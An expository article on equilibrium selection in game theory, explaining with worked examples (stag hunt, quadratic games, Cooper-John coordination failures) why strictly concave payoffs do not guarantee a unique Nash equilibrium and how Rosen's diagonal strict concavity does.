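# Equilibrium selection in games with multiple equilibria: why strict concavity alone does not fix which equilibrium is played

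## What is the equilibrium selection problem?

In game theory, the equilibrium selection problem is to determine which equilibrium players will reach, or ought to reach, when a game has more than one. This usually means a Nash equilibrium, defined by the mathematician John Nash in 1950 as a combination of choices in which every player does as well as possible given the others' choices. Economists use the concept to analyse oligopoly, auctions and bargaining, and biologists use it to study how animals compete. Many of the games they study have several or even infinitely many equilibria, and Nash's definition alone does not predict which one the players will reach.

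### Games, best replies and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) surveys "normal form" games in which the players choose simultaneously and independently, and no outside authority enforces agreements between them. A profile is a list of choices, one for each player.

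The payoffs represent a player's preferences, including preferences over gambles, rather than sums of money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a player's ranking of lotteries meets some basic consistency conditions, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the player always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number (explained in Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996, *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*). The payoffs therefore already account for any dislike of risk. When a player in the examples below has reason to prefer a "safe" action, it is because the player is unsure what the other player will do.

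A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against given actions of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. Write uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for player i's payoff when i takes action aᵢ and the others take the actions a₋ᵢ. The profile a is then an equilibrium if

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action bᵢ.

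If the inequality is strict for every alternative, so that each player would lose by any deviation made alone, the equilibrium is strict.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy attaches a probability to each of a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one of them. Because the expected payoff of a mixture is the average of the payoffs of its parts, a mixture can be a best reply only if every action in it is a best reply. A player who mixes in equilibrium is therefore indifferent between the actions in the mixture, and a mixed equilibrium is never strict. Some theorists have found it hard to see why an indifferent player would randomise in exactly the right proportions. Hillas and Kohlberg describe another interpretation, which they think may be becoming the preferred one, in which the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about what this player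 will do and the player need not actually randomise.

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

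### The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two strict equilibria. In one, both hunt stag, and a hunter who switches alone gets 3 instead of 4. In the other, both hunt hare, and a hunter who switches alone gets 0 instead of 2. The profiles in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare are not equilibria, because either hunter would gain by switching to match the other.

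The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Suppose a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p. Stag then yields 4p on average, and hare yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The two are equal at p = 2/3. Above that probability stag is the only best reply, and below it hare is. If both hunt stag with probability 2/3, each is indifferent between the two actions, so neither can gain by changing. No other mixture is an equilibrium, because if one hunter hunts stag with any other probability, the other has a single best reply, and the first hunter's only best reply to that is to choose the same action with certainty.

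In this mixed equilibrium each hunter expects 8/3, which is more than the 2 they each get from hunting hare together, even though they choose different animals four times in nine. The equilibrium is fragile because if each hunter comes to think the other's probability of hunting stag is even slightly above 2/3, both strictly prefer stag.

The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values, but the values still affect how sure a hunter must be of the other. In Hillas and Kohlberg's stag hunt, each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 8 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 7. The pure equilibria are the same two, but a hunter now needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag before it is worth doing the same. Hillas and Kohlberg remark that which equilibrium is more likely depends on whether rational players in general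 would tend to play safe in such a game or coordinate on what is efficient, and the payoff table does not settle that.

The second example, the battle of the sexes, adds a conflict of interest. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football.

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Going to the opera together and going to the football together are both strict equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 3/4. The row player is then indifferent, because the expected payoff is 3/4 from both the opera (3 × 1/4) and the football (1 × 3/4), and the same holds for the column player with the events reversed. The players meet with probability only 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of 3/4, which is less than the 1 that the less favoured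 partner gets in either pure equilibrium.

Van Damme reports a 1993 result of Faruk Gul and colleagues that, setting aside exceptional payoffs, a finite game with k pure equilibria has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in total. A game with two strict equilibria should therefore have at least three, including a mixed one.

### Nash's argument for a unique prediction

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave a reason to expect players to be at an equilibrium. He never published it elsewhere, but *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces the passage. Nash says that a rational prediction of rational play "should be unique", that the players should be able to deduce it and use it, and that knowing what to expect of the others should not lead any player to act against it.

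Suppose a theory of rational play predicts one profile for a game, and the players know the theory. If the profile were not an equilibrium, at least one player who believed the prediction would do better by deviating from it, which would make the prediction false. So the profile must be an equilibrium.

Nash's argument is good, but its conclusion is limited. It assumes a unique prediction, as van Damme stressed in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, but does not establish that there is one. This assumption is harmless in a game with a single equilibrium, because the players can find the only candidate. In the stag hunt, the argument rules out the mismatched profiles but leaves three equilibria. A theory that predicted stag would be self-confirming, and so would one that predicted hare. A hunter who follows Nash's reasoning can therefore conclude that the right prediction, if there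 is one, is among the three, but still does not know whether to hunt stag.

The theory could give up uniqueness and recommend several actions to each player. How much this helps depends on how the players treat the recommendations. In the permissive version, an action is acceptable if it is a best reply to *some* belief about the other player, provided that belief gives weight only to actions that are acceptable for the other player in the same sense. Game theorists call such actions rationalizable. In the stag hunt, both actions are rationalizable for both hunters, so the theory rules out nothing, and one hunter can hunt the stag while the other hunts a hare without either having reasoned badly.

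Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, argue that Nash's own theory requires the stricter version, in which an acceptable action must be a best reply to *all* of the other player's acceptable actions. They show that sets of actions meet this condition exactly when every combination drawn from them is an equilibrium. Having several equilibria is then not a problem if they are interchangeable, meaning that the players still reach an equilibrium when each plays an action from a different one. Two-person games of pure conflict have this property, but the stag hunt lacks it because the hunters are not in equilibrium when one hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

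For games like this, Hu and Kaneko conclude that players need more than beliefs about payoffs and the ability to reason to reach a decision. They also need something like a social norm. Hu and Kaneko see this as a limit on what players can work out alone, not as a point against Nash. In their example, which is starker than the stag hunt, two players get 2 each if both take their first action, 1 each if both take their second, and nothing otherwise. Rational players may well both take the first action, but the fact that it is better for both does not by itself give either a reason to take it, since it is worth taking only if the other does too. Concluding that they will take it requires a further principle, that players expect one another to aim at what is best for all, which is not part of best-reply reasoning.

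Nash encountered this problem in his work on bargaining. Two players each name a demand. If the demands are jointly feasible, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. When they are dividing a single unit, every pair of demands that exactly uses it up is an equilibrium, including 50–50 and 99–1. To remove what he called "this troublesome non-uniqueness", Nash "smoothed" the game. He replaced the sharp line between feasible and infeasible demands with a probability of success that falls quickly beyond the line, then let the smoothing shrink to nothing. The equilibria of the smoothed games converge to the division with the largest product of the players' gains, which here is half each. Nash therefore obtained a unique answer, but only for one class of games, and by adding something that was not in the original game.

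### The problem as Harsanyi and Selten posed it

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wrote, in a sentence van Damme quotes, that the basic task of game theory is to tell us "what strategies rational players will follow" and what they can rationally expect of one another. Because a list of equilibria does neither, their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, proposed criteria meant to single out one equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game, that is, any game without enforceable agreements.

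In the battle of the sexes, the rule "do what the row player prefers" would work perfectly if both players followed it, and so would "do what the column player prefers". Such rules are easy to find, but it is hard to give each player, thinking alone, a reason to settle on the same rule as the other.

### Two ways to fail

Players without such a rule can go wrong in two ways. They may settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them, as when both hunters go for hares and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they could have had from the stag. Both have predicted the other's choice correctly and neither can gain by switching alone, so the bad outcome may last. Players may also aim at different equilibria and reach none. If one hunter goes after the stag and gets 0 while the other takes a hare and gets 3, at least one of them has guessed wrong. Their total payoff is 3, less than the 4 they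 would have had if both had hunted hares.

In the stag hunt, players can fail to coordinate, or they can coordinate on the equilibrium that is worse for both. In the battle of the sexes, neither pure equilibrium is worse for both players, so the main danger is that one goes to the opera and the other to the football match. The mixed equilibrium of that game has elements of both failures. The players' expectations are correct, but both do worse than in either pure equilibrium, and they go to different events more than half the time.

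The remedies also differ. Any shared signal is enough to prevent a mismatch. Hillas and Kohlberg use the same battle of the sexes to show that if both players watch one fair coin and go to the opera on heads and the football on tails, neither gains by deviating. Each player's expected payoff is then 2, compared with 3/4 in the mixed equilibrium. A coin doesn't help hunters who already agree on hares, because each needs a reason to expect the other to hunt stag. Talking beforehand doesn't supply that reason, because a hunter who privately intends to take a hare still gets 3 instead of 2 if the other hunts stag, and so would promise to hunt stag whatever he planned to do.

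### Existence, uniqueness, refinement and selection

Equilibrium selection is distinct from three related problems. The first is existence, or whether a game has any equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game does. The second is uniqueness, or whether a game has only one equilibrium. If it does, there is nothing to select. The third is refinement, which adds requirements to rule out defective equilibria, such as those that rest on a threat the player would not want to carry out. Refinement can leave several equilibria, but a selection rule must pick exactly one.

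According to Hillas and Kohlberg, refinement deals with flaws in particular equilibria, while selection deals with the number of equilibria. In their example, two players get 10 each at one equilibrium, 1 each at another, and nothing if they mismatch. They grant that the second equilibrium is unintuitive but insist that it is self-enforcing, because a player who expects it does best by playing along. A refinement that tests only whether an equilibrium is self-enforcing therefore cannot rule it out. A theory of selection must still choose between the two and justify the choice.

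A game with only one equilibrium has no selection problem, so it is natural to look for conditions on the payoffs that guarantee uniqueness. Gérard Debreu proved in 1952 that an equilibrium in pure strategies exists whenever the players choose from convex, compact sets and the payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave in each player's own action, which roughly means that a player's payoff has a single peak or plateau as that action varies. Strict concavity is a stronger condition that gives each player exactly one best reply to whatever the others do, but the game can still have more than one equilibrium.

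## Why can strictly concave payoffs leave several equilibria?

A function of one variable is concave if no chord, meaning a straight line between two points on its graph, rises above the graph. It is strictly concave if every chord lies strictly below the graph except at the chord's two ends. A dome is strictly concave. A straight line and a hill with a flat top are concave but not strictly concave, because some of their chords lie along the graph. A function whose second derivative is negative everywhere is strictly concave.

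Each player's payoff in a game depends on everyone's actions, but own-payoff strict concavity requires it to be strictly concave only in that player's own action, with the others' actions held fixed. With two players, we can picture player 1's payoff as the height of a landscape, with player 1's action x running from west to east and player 2's action y from south to north. Every west–east cross-section must then be a dome, but the condition does not restrict cross-sections in other directions or the path that the top of the dome follows from south to north. That path is player 1's best reply to each y. The equilibria are the points where it meets player 2's best-reply path, and own-payoff strict concavity allows the two paths to meet several times.

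### What the condition guarantees

If a player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action and their set of actions is convex, they never have two best replies to the same actions of the others. If two different actions both gave the highest available payoff, the action halfway between them would also be available and, by strict concavity, would give a higher payoff, which is a contradiction. If the set is also compact (an interval that includes both its ends, for instance) and the payoff is continuous, a highest payoff exists, so the player has exactly one best reply to any given actions of the others.

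An equilibrium in pure strategies also exists, by Debreu's theorem. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, proves the theorem for concave payoffs by combining the players' best replies into one map, which takes each profile to the best replies against it. A fixed point of this map is an equilibrium. When payoffs are strictly concave, the map is single-valued and continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. By that theorem, every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has at least one fixed point, but it may have many. The identity map, for example, is continuous and fixes every point.

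Strict concavity also makes every equilibrium strict, because each player has a single best reply and gets a lower payoff from any other choice. No player mixes in equilibrium, because an average of strictly concave payoffs is itself strictly concave, which leaves a single best reply even to an opponent who mixes. The indifference behind the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt therefore cannot arise.

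Many textbook games with strictly concave payoffs have only one equilibrium, but strict concavity alone does not guarantee this. In an example from Sakos, two firms choose how much of the same good to produce, the price is 14 minus their total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. Firm A's profit is then −q_A² − q_A q_B + 12q_A, which is strictly concave in q_A, and its best reply is half of 12 − q_B. In the only equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units. Uniqueness here also depends on each firm cutting its output by only half a unit for each unit its rival adds.

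Lasaulce, Debbah and Altman (2009), in *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games*, knew of no general uniqueness theorem to match Debreu's existence theorem. They recommend J. B. Rosen's 1965 uniqueness theorem, which adds a condition on how the players' actions interact.

### The quadratic game

A small game shows how much the interaction between the players' actions matters. Player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 chooses a number y, both between −1 and 1. Player 1 gets −x²/2 + axy and player 2 gets −y²/2 + bxy, where a and b are fixed numbers. The second derivative of each payoff in the player's own action is −1, so the payoffs are equally concave in those actions whatever a and b are.

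Player 1's marginal payoff is −x + ay, which is zero at x = ay. Player 1's best reply is therefore ay if ay lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise whichever of −1 and 1 is nearer to ay. Similarly, player 2's best reply is bx or, if bx lies outside that interval, the nearer endpoint.

When a = b = 1/2, each player's best response is half the other's action, so an equilibrium must satisfy x = y/2 and y = x/2. Substituting gives x = x/4, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0).

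With a = b = 1, each player wants to match the other exactly, and every point with x = y is an equilibrium.

With a = b = 2, each player's best reply is double the other's choice, or the nearest end of the interval from −1 to 1 if doubling would go past it. If y is 1/2 or more, player 1 chooses 1, and player 2's best reply to that is also 1, so (1, 1) is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, (−1, −1) is an equilibrium. If y is strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, player 1 chooses 2y, and player 2's best reply is then 4y or an end of the interval. This equals y only if y is 0, so (0, 0) is the third and last equilibrium.

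With a = b = −2, each player wants to go twice as far as the other in the opposite direction, and the equilibria are (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| a | b | Equilibria | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | every (c, c) with c from −1 to 1 | c²/2 |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0, 3/2, 3/2 |
| −2 | −2 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 0, 3/2, 3/2 |
| 2 | −2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

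The last row has the strongest interaction in the table but only one equilibrium. Player 1 wants to follow player 2, who wants to get away, so their best replies are consistent only at zero. The number of equilibria in this game depends on the product ab. A small rise in x changes player 2's best reply by b times as much, and that changes player 1's best reply by ab times as much. If ab is below 1, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If it is exactly 1, there is a line segment of equilibria, and if it is above 1, there are three.

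*On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) uses the version with a = b = 1, written as costs to be minimised. Its players, Betty and Sue, each pay for energy and occupy adjoining rooms that exchange heat. Every point where their settings are equal is a strict equilibrium, even though other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to it. This is possible because strictness concerns only deviations by one player alone. At (0.3, 0.3), either player would lose by moving to 0.4 alone, but if both moved there, each player's payoff would rise from 0.045 to 0.08.

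A continuum like this exists only at exact parameter values. In a game where players can choose any real number, Ratliff and colleagues change one of the two interaction coefficients from 1 to any other value and find that only (0, 0) remains. In the game on [−1, 1], lowering a below 1 also leaves only (0, 0), but raising it above 1 leaves (0, 0) and two further equilibria at which player 1 is at an end of the interval. The unbounded line has no ends, so if the players left zero with a above 1, player 1 would keep moving further out than player 2, player 2 would keep catching up, and neither would stop.

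In the version with a = b = 2, payoffs also can't determine which of the two outer equilibria, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), is played, because each gives both players 3/2. Reversing the sign of both actions turns one into the other without changing the game, so a selection rule that ignores the names of the actions can't select one over the other. Only (0, 0) is unchanged by the reversal, and it is the worst of the three equilibria for both players.

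### The slope of the best reply

In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (1988), the economists Russell Cooper and Andrew John found the same mechanism behind several models of economies that get stuck at low activity. They consider any number of identical players, each of whom chooses an effort between zero and some maximum, and assume that each player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own effort. V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff to a player who chooses eᵢ when all the others choose e, and the reaction function gives the best eᵢ for each e. A symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone chooses the same effort, is a point where the reaction function crosses the 45-degree line.

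Write V₁ for the player's marginal payoff from effort, which is zero at an interior best reply. If the others raise their effort by one small unit, V₁ changes by V₁₂. The player then adjusts until V₁ is zero again, and each unit of adjustment changes V₁ by V₁₁. The slope of the reaction function is therefore

−V₁₂ / V₁₁.

Own-payoff strict concavity makes V₁₁ negative but doesn't limit V₁₂, so the reaction function's slope can have either sign and any size. More curvature flattens the reaction function for a given interaction, but a stronger interaction can offset this. In the quadratic game, V₁₁ is −1 and V₁₂ is a, so the slope is a. Replacing x²/2 and y²/2 with x² and y² would reduce the slope to a/2, so the interaction would have to be twice as strong to produce several equilibria.

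When V₁₂ is positive, more effort by the others raises the marginal payoff to a player's own effort, so the player's best reply rises. Economists call this strategic complementarity. Cooper and John show that a game with several symmetric equilibria must have complementarity over some range, since a continuous reaction function that never rises can cross the 45-degree line only once. The slope of the reaction function must also be at least 1 somewhere, because between two crossings the function must rise as much as the line does. A slope of at least 1 still doesn't guarantee several equilibria, because the steep stretch may lie entirely above or below the line.

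A slope above 1 *at* a symmetric equilibrium does guarantee at least three symmetric equilibria. Just to the right of that point, the reaction function is above the line, but it cannot exceed the maximum effort, so it must meet the line again further right. Just to the left, it is below the line, and effort cannot be negative, so it must meet the line again further left. The argument fails without these limits on effort, as it does for Betty and Sue.

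The slope also matters when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose an outside change makes every player want to do t more at any given level of the others' effort. If the slope is constant at ρ, each player ends up doing t/(1 − ρ) more, because each responds to the others' responses. Cooper and John give an example with two sectors in which each sector's output rises by half a unit for every unit the other produces. The slope is therefore 1/2, and the final effect is twice the initial one. With a slope of 0.9, it would be ten times as large. As the slope approaches 1, the equilibrium can remain unique while its location becomes very sensitive to small errors in the payoffs.

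Games with strategic complementarity are common. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) lists bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology among its examples. The strength of the complementarity varies even within one industry. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) cites a study of Belgian manufacturers that found strong complementarity in large firms' pricing and none in small firms'. Finding complementarity in data doesn't establish that there are several equilibria, because that also depends on the slope of the players' best responses.

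### Which of the equilibria is better?

A game has positive spillovers if each player gains when the others raise their effort. Cooper and John prove that, if spillovers are positive at every effort level, every player prefers the symmetric equilibria with higher effort. As the others' effort rises and a player moves along their reaction function, the player gains directly from the others' extra effort. The player's own effort changes too, but near a best reply a small change in it barely affects the payoff. So the payoff rises all the way from the lower equilibrium to the higher one.

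The quadratic game with a = b = 2 doesn't meet this condition. A rise in y helps player 1 when x is positive and hurts them when x is negative, so (−1, −1) is as good as (1, 1).

Cooper and John illustrate the ranking with a simplified version of a model that Peter Diamond published in 1982. Each person gets one opportunity to produce a good, at a cost unknown in advance, and must then find someone to trade with, since people cannot consume what they make. Unsold goods perish. A person's strategy is a cutoff, the highest cost at which they will produce. Everyone meets one other person at random, so the chance of a trade equals the share of people who have produced.

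Suppose that consuming a good is worth 10 and that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If everyone else has a cutoff of 4, then 40 per cent of them produce, a good is worth 4 on average to the person who makes it, and the best cutoff is also 4. By the same reasoning, every cutoff from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium. A person's expected payoff is (−eᵢ²/2 + e·eᵢ)/10, which is the quadratic game with a = b = 1 apart from the factor of 1/10. Everyone expects 0.8 when the shared cutoff is 4 and 5 when it is 10, but nobody can move from the first equilibrium to the second by changing their own cutoff alone.

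If most costs lie near the middle of the range instead, there are three equilibria rather than a continuum. Suppose 30 per cent of costs are below 4, half are below 5 and 70 per cent are below 6. A cutoff of 5 is then an equilibrium, but the best reply is 7 if the others use 6, and 3 if they use 4. In the other two equilibria, either everybody produces or nobody does. (With costs like these the payoff need not be concave in the cutoff everywhere, but it still has a single peak, so best replies stay unique.) Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, also finds three equilibria in a model of search or technology adoption where the benefit of a person's effort is an S-shaped function of everyone's average effort. In that model, the equilibrium with the highest activity is the best for everyone.

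In games with many players, the equilibria cannot always be ranked from lowest to highest. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives an example with six people on a network, each of whom prefers the higher of two actions when more than 60 per cent of their neighbours choose it. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the low action or for everyone to choose the high one. There are two more equilibria, in each of which four people choose the high action, but not the same four, so neither equilibrium is higher than the other. Neary shows that the highest equilibrium below such a pair can be found by starting each person at the lower of their actions in the two equilibria, then letting anyone who wants to move down do so until nobody wants to. In this example, everyone ends up choosing the low action.

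### When best replies fall

The equilibria (1, −1) and (−1, 1) of the quadratic game with a = b = −2 arise without strategic complementarity as Cooper and John define it. Each player's best reply falls as the other's action rises, which economists call strategic substitutability. Falling best replies can therefore coexist with several equilibria. This is consistent with Cooper and John's result, which covers symmetric equilibria, because the only symmetric equilibrium here is (0, 0).

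With two players, the difference is partly a matter of how actions are labeled. If we describe player 2 as choosing z = −y instead of y, player 1's payoff of −x²/2 − 2xy becomes −x²/2 + 2xz, and the game becomes the one with a = b = 2. Vives and Vravosinos point out that the same reversal works for two firms that compete in quantities.

Reversing players' actions cannot turn substitutes into complements when three players all affect one another, because reversing one player's actions changes the sign of that player's two links but not of the link between the other two. In *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, Neary (2026) proves that such a relabelling works exactly when the players divide into two groups with links only between the groups. The relabelled game has the same number of equilibria as the original.

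A three-player game can still have many equilibria when no relabelling is available. Suppose each player's payoff is −xᵢ²/2 − 2xᵢ(xⱼ + xₖ), where xⱼ and xₖ are the other two players' actions and all actions are again between −1 and 1. Each payoff's curvature in the player's own action is still −1, and the game has thirteen equilibria. In one, all three players are at 0. In six, the players are at 1, −1 and 0 in some order. In the remaining six, one player is at 1 or −1 and the other two are both at 2/3 with the opposite sign, as in (1, −2/3, −2/3).

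The number of equilibria again depends on how strongly players respond to one another. Vives and Vravosinos report that there is only one equilibrium if each player's best reply depends on the sum of the others' actions and falls by less than one unit for each unit that the sum rises. The firms in Sakos's example meet this condition because their best replies fall by half a unit, but the three players just described do not, because theirs fall by two. When players are linked in a network, the limit also depends on the pattern of links. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) describes a result for games with straight-line best replies, in which the limit is 1 divided by the absolute value of the network's lowest eigenvalue, which can be computed from the list of links. The limit is 1 for two linked players and 1/2 for one player linked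 to four others who have no links among themselves, so a strength of interaction that leaves only one equilibrium between two players can produce several in a larger group.

### Why finite games do not meet the condition

The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes do not satisfy own-payoff strict concavity. Players in these games choose from a finite list of actions, so their choices are continuous only if they can mix. As Lasaulce and colleagues note, a player's expected payoff is then linear in that player's own probabilities, so it is not strictly concave.

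In the stag hunt, suppose one hunter hunts stag with probability q and the other with probability p. The first hunter expects

2 + p + q(3p − 2).

For any given p, this payoff is a straight line in q, which slopes upwards if p is above 2/3 and downwards if p is below it. At p = 2/3 the line is flat and every q is a best reply. A straight line is concave, so an equilibrium is still guaranteed, but the best reply is no longer always unique. Cooper and John's formula does not apply, because it divides by the second derivative in q, which is zero here. In the quadratic game with a = b = 2, the best reply climbs from −1 to 1 as the other player's action goes from −1/2 to 1/2. In the stag hunt it jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 2/3. Both games have three equilibria, with the middle one on the steep part of the best reply. Deviating alone from the middle equilibrium lowers a player's payoff in the quadratic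 game, where it is (0, 0), but not in the stag hunt, where it is mixed.

A game without strictly concave payoffs can still have only one equilibrium. Rasmusen (2005) describes a game in which a government decides whether to give aid to a pauper, who decides whether to look for work. The government wants to help the pauper only if he tries to work, and the pauper would rather not work if aid is certain. Each payoff is a straight line in the player's own probability, as in any finite game. In the only equilibrium, the government gives aid with probability 0.5 and the pauper looks for work with probability 0.2. As in the example with a = 2 and b = −2, one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

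Subtracting a small multiple of q² from each player's payoff makes a finite game strictly concave. Each hunter then has a single best reply to every p, but the best reply still rises very steeply near p = 2/3, and the hunters still have three equilibria.

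## What stronger conditions make the equilibrium unique?

The payoffs of the quadratic game are equally concave whether it has one equilibrium or three, so a condition that guarantees uniqueness must also limit how strongly each player's action affects the others' marginal payoffs. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proposed the best-known condition of this kind, diagonal strict concavity. The theorem requires this condition, which is stronger than strict concavity of each player's payoff in their own action, although according to the paper's abstract there is a unique equilibrium for "every strictly concave game".

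### Diagonal strict concavity

Write mᵢ(s) for player i's marginal payoff at the profile s, which is the rate at which uᵢ changes as player i alone raises sᵢ. Give each player a positive weight rᵢ. The game is diagonally strictly concave for these weights if, for every two different profiles s and t,

Σᵢ rᵢ [mᵢ(s) − mᵢ(t)] (sᵢ − tᵢ) < 0.

Suppose all the players raise their actions together, moving from t to s. The condition then requires that the weighted sum of the changes in their marginal payoffs, each multiplied by the size of that player's move, be negative. One player's marginal payoff may rise if the others' fall by enough.

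The sum includes weights because the units of a player's payoff are arbitrary. Doubling all of one player's payoffs doubles that player's term in the sum but changes nobody's best reply. The theorem requires the condition to hold for only one set of weights.

Diagonal strict concavity implies that each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action. If two profiles differ only in player i's action, every other player's term in the condition is zero, so player i's marginal payoff must fall as that action rises.

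The reverse is false. In an example from *Teoria dei giochi* (2024), a lecture course at the University of Pisa, player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and their payoffs are −x² + 2xy and −y² + 3xy. Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both equilibria. Player 1's marginal payoff is 0 at both points, while player 2's is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so the sum is positive whatever the weights.

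### Why there cannot be two equilibria

The proof, which Ui (2007), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, gives in a slightly more general form, takes only a few lines. Suppose that s and t are both equilibria. At s, player i cannot gain by moving a little towards tᵢ, so

mᵢ(s)(tᵢ − sᵢ) ≤ 0.

At t, player i cannot gain by moving a little towards sᵢ, so

mᵢ(t)(sᵢ − tᵢ) ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities and changing the sign gives

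[mᵢ(s) − mᵢ(t)](sᵢ − tᵢ) ≥ 0.

This holds for every player, so the weighted sum over players is also at least zero. Diagonal strict concavity makes that sum negative whenever s and t differ, so they must be the same profile.

These are inequalities because a player's marginal payoff can be nonzero at an end of the available range. In the quadratic game with a = b = 2, each player's marginal payoff is −1 at (−1, −1) and 1 at (1, 1). Between these points, each player's action and marginal payoff both rise by 2, so each player's term is 4 times that player's weight, and the condition fails.

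The proof also assumes that each player can move towards the other equilibrium whatever the other players do, which may not be true if the players share a constraint.

### Finding the weights

Checking every pair of profiles is rarely practical, so Rosen also gave a test that uses derivatives, described in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016). Let G be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢ times the rate at which mᵢ changes with player j's action. The game is diagonally strictly concave if G + Gᵀ, the sum of G and its transpose, is negative definite at every profile. A symmetric matrix M is negative definite if hᵀMh is negative for every nonzero vector h. For a two-by-two matrix, this means the diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is positive.

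In the quadratic game, the marginal payoffs are −x + ay and −y + bx. With weights 1 and r, the diagonal entries of G + Gᵀ are −2 and −2r, and the other two entries are both a + rb. The test is therefore

4r > (a + rb)²,

which we can rearrange as

4r(1 − ab) > (a − rb)².

If ab is 1 or more, the left side of the second inequality is never positive, so no weights work. If ab is below 1, some r works. When a and b have the same sign, r = a/b makes the right side of the second inequality zero. When they have opposite signs, r = −a/b makes the right side of the first inequality zero. If b is zero, any large enough r works, and if a is zero, any small enough r works. So suitable weights exist exactly when ab is below 1, which is also exactly when the game has only one equilibrium.

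Take a = 4 and b = 0.1, so that player 1 responds strongly to player 2 but player 2 hardly responds to player 1. Equal weights fail the test, because 4 is less than 4.1², or 16.81. The game passes with r = (1, 40), because 160 is greater than 8², or 64. If player 1's weight stays at 1, any weight on player 2 between about 5.1 and 314.9 also works.

When a = 4 and b = −4, equal weights work because a + b = 0. The players respond strongly to each other, but the two effects cancel in the sum.

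### Checking the condition by computer

The matrix in the quadratic game is the same at every profile, but in most games it varies, so one has to check infinitely many matrices. In *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether a game with polynomial payoffs is concave or monotone is NP-hard, even when the payoffs are of degree 3 in a player's own action. (A monotone game meets the non-strict version of Rosen's condition with equal weights.) Therefore, no efficient method can settle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

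Their alternative is to search for a particular kind of proof. In the quadratic game with a = b = 0.6 and equal weights, the test requires h² + k² − 1.2hk to be positive for all changes h in x and k in y that are not both zero. This is true because

h² + k² − 1.2hk = 0.4(h² + k²) + 0.6(h − k)²,

and a sum of squares with positive coefficients cannot be negative. For other polynomial games, Leon and colleagues have a computer look for similar identities of higher and higher degree. Each level of the search takes polynomial time, and if a game passes the strict version of the matrix test, some level will find a proof. Nobody can say in advance how high that level will be, and a failed search at one level doesn't show that the game has several equilibria.

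The method took about 0.05 seconds to certify a two-player game with payoffs of degree 4. Finding the closest game that passes at a given level took about 38 seconds for a game of degree 8. Problems of degree 4 or 6 are currently feasible with up to about a dozen variables. The method uses equal weights, so it could not certify the game with a = 4 and b = 0.1 at any level unless someone first multiplied player 2's payoffs by a number such as 40.

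### Unique equilibria that the test misses

A game can fail the test and still have a single equilibrium. Suppose we add 4x to player 1's payoff in the quadratic game with a = b = 2. Player 1's marginal payoff is now 4 − x + 2y, which is at least 1 everywhere, so player 1 always chooses 1. Player 2's best reply is also 1, so (1, 1) is the only equilibrium. The game still fails the test because the matrix depends only on how marginal payoffs vary, and adding 4x changes only their level.

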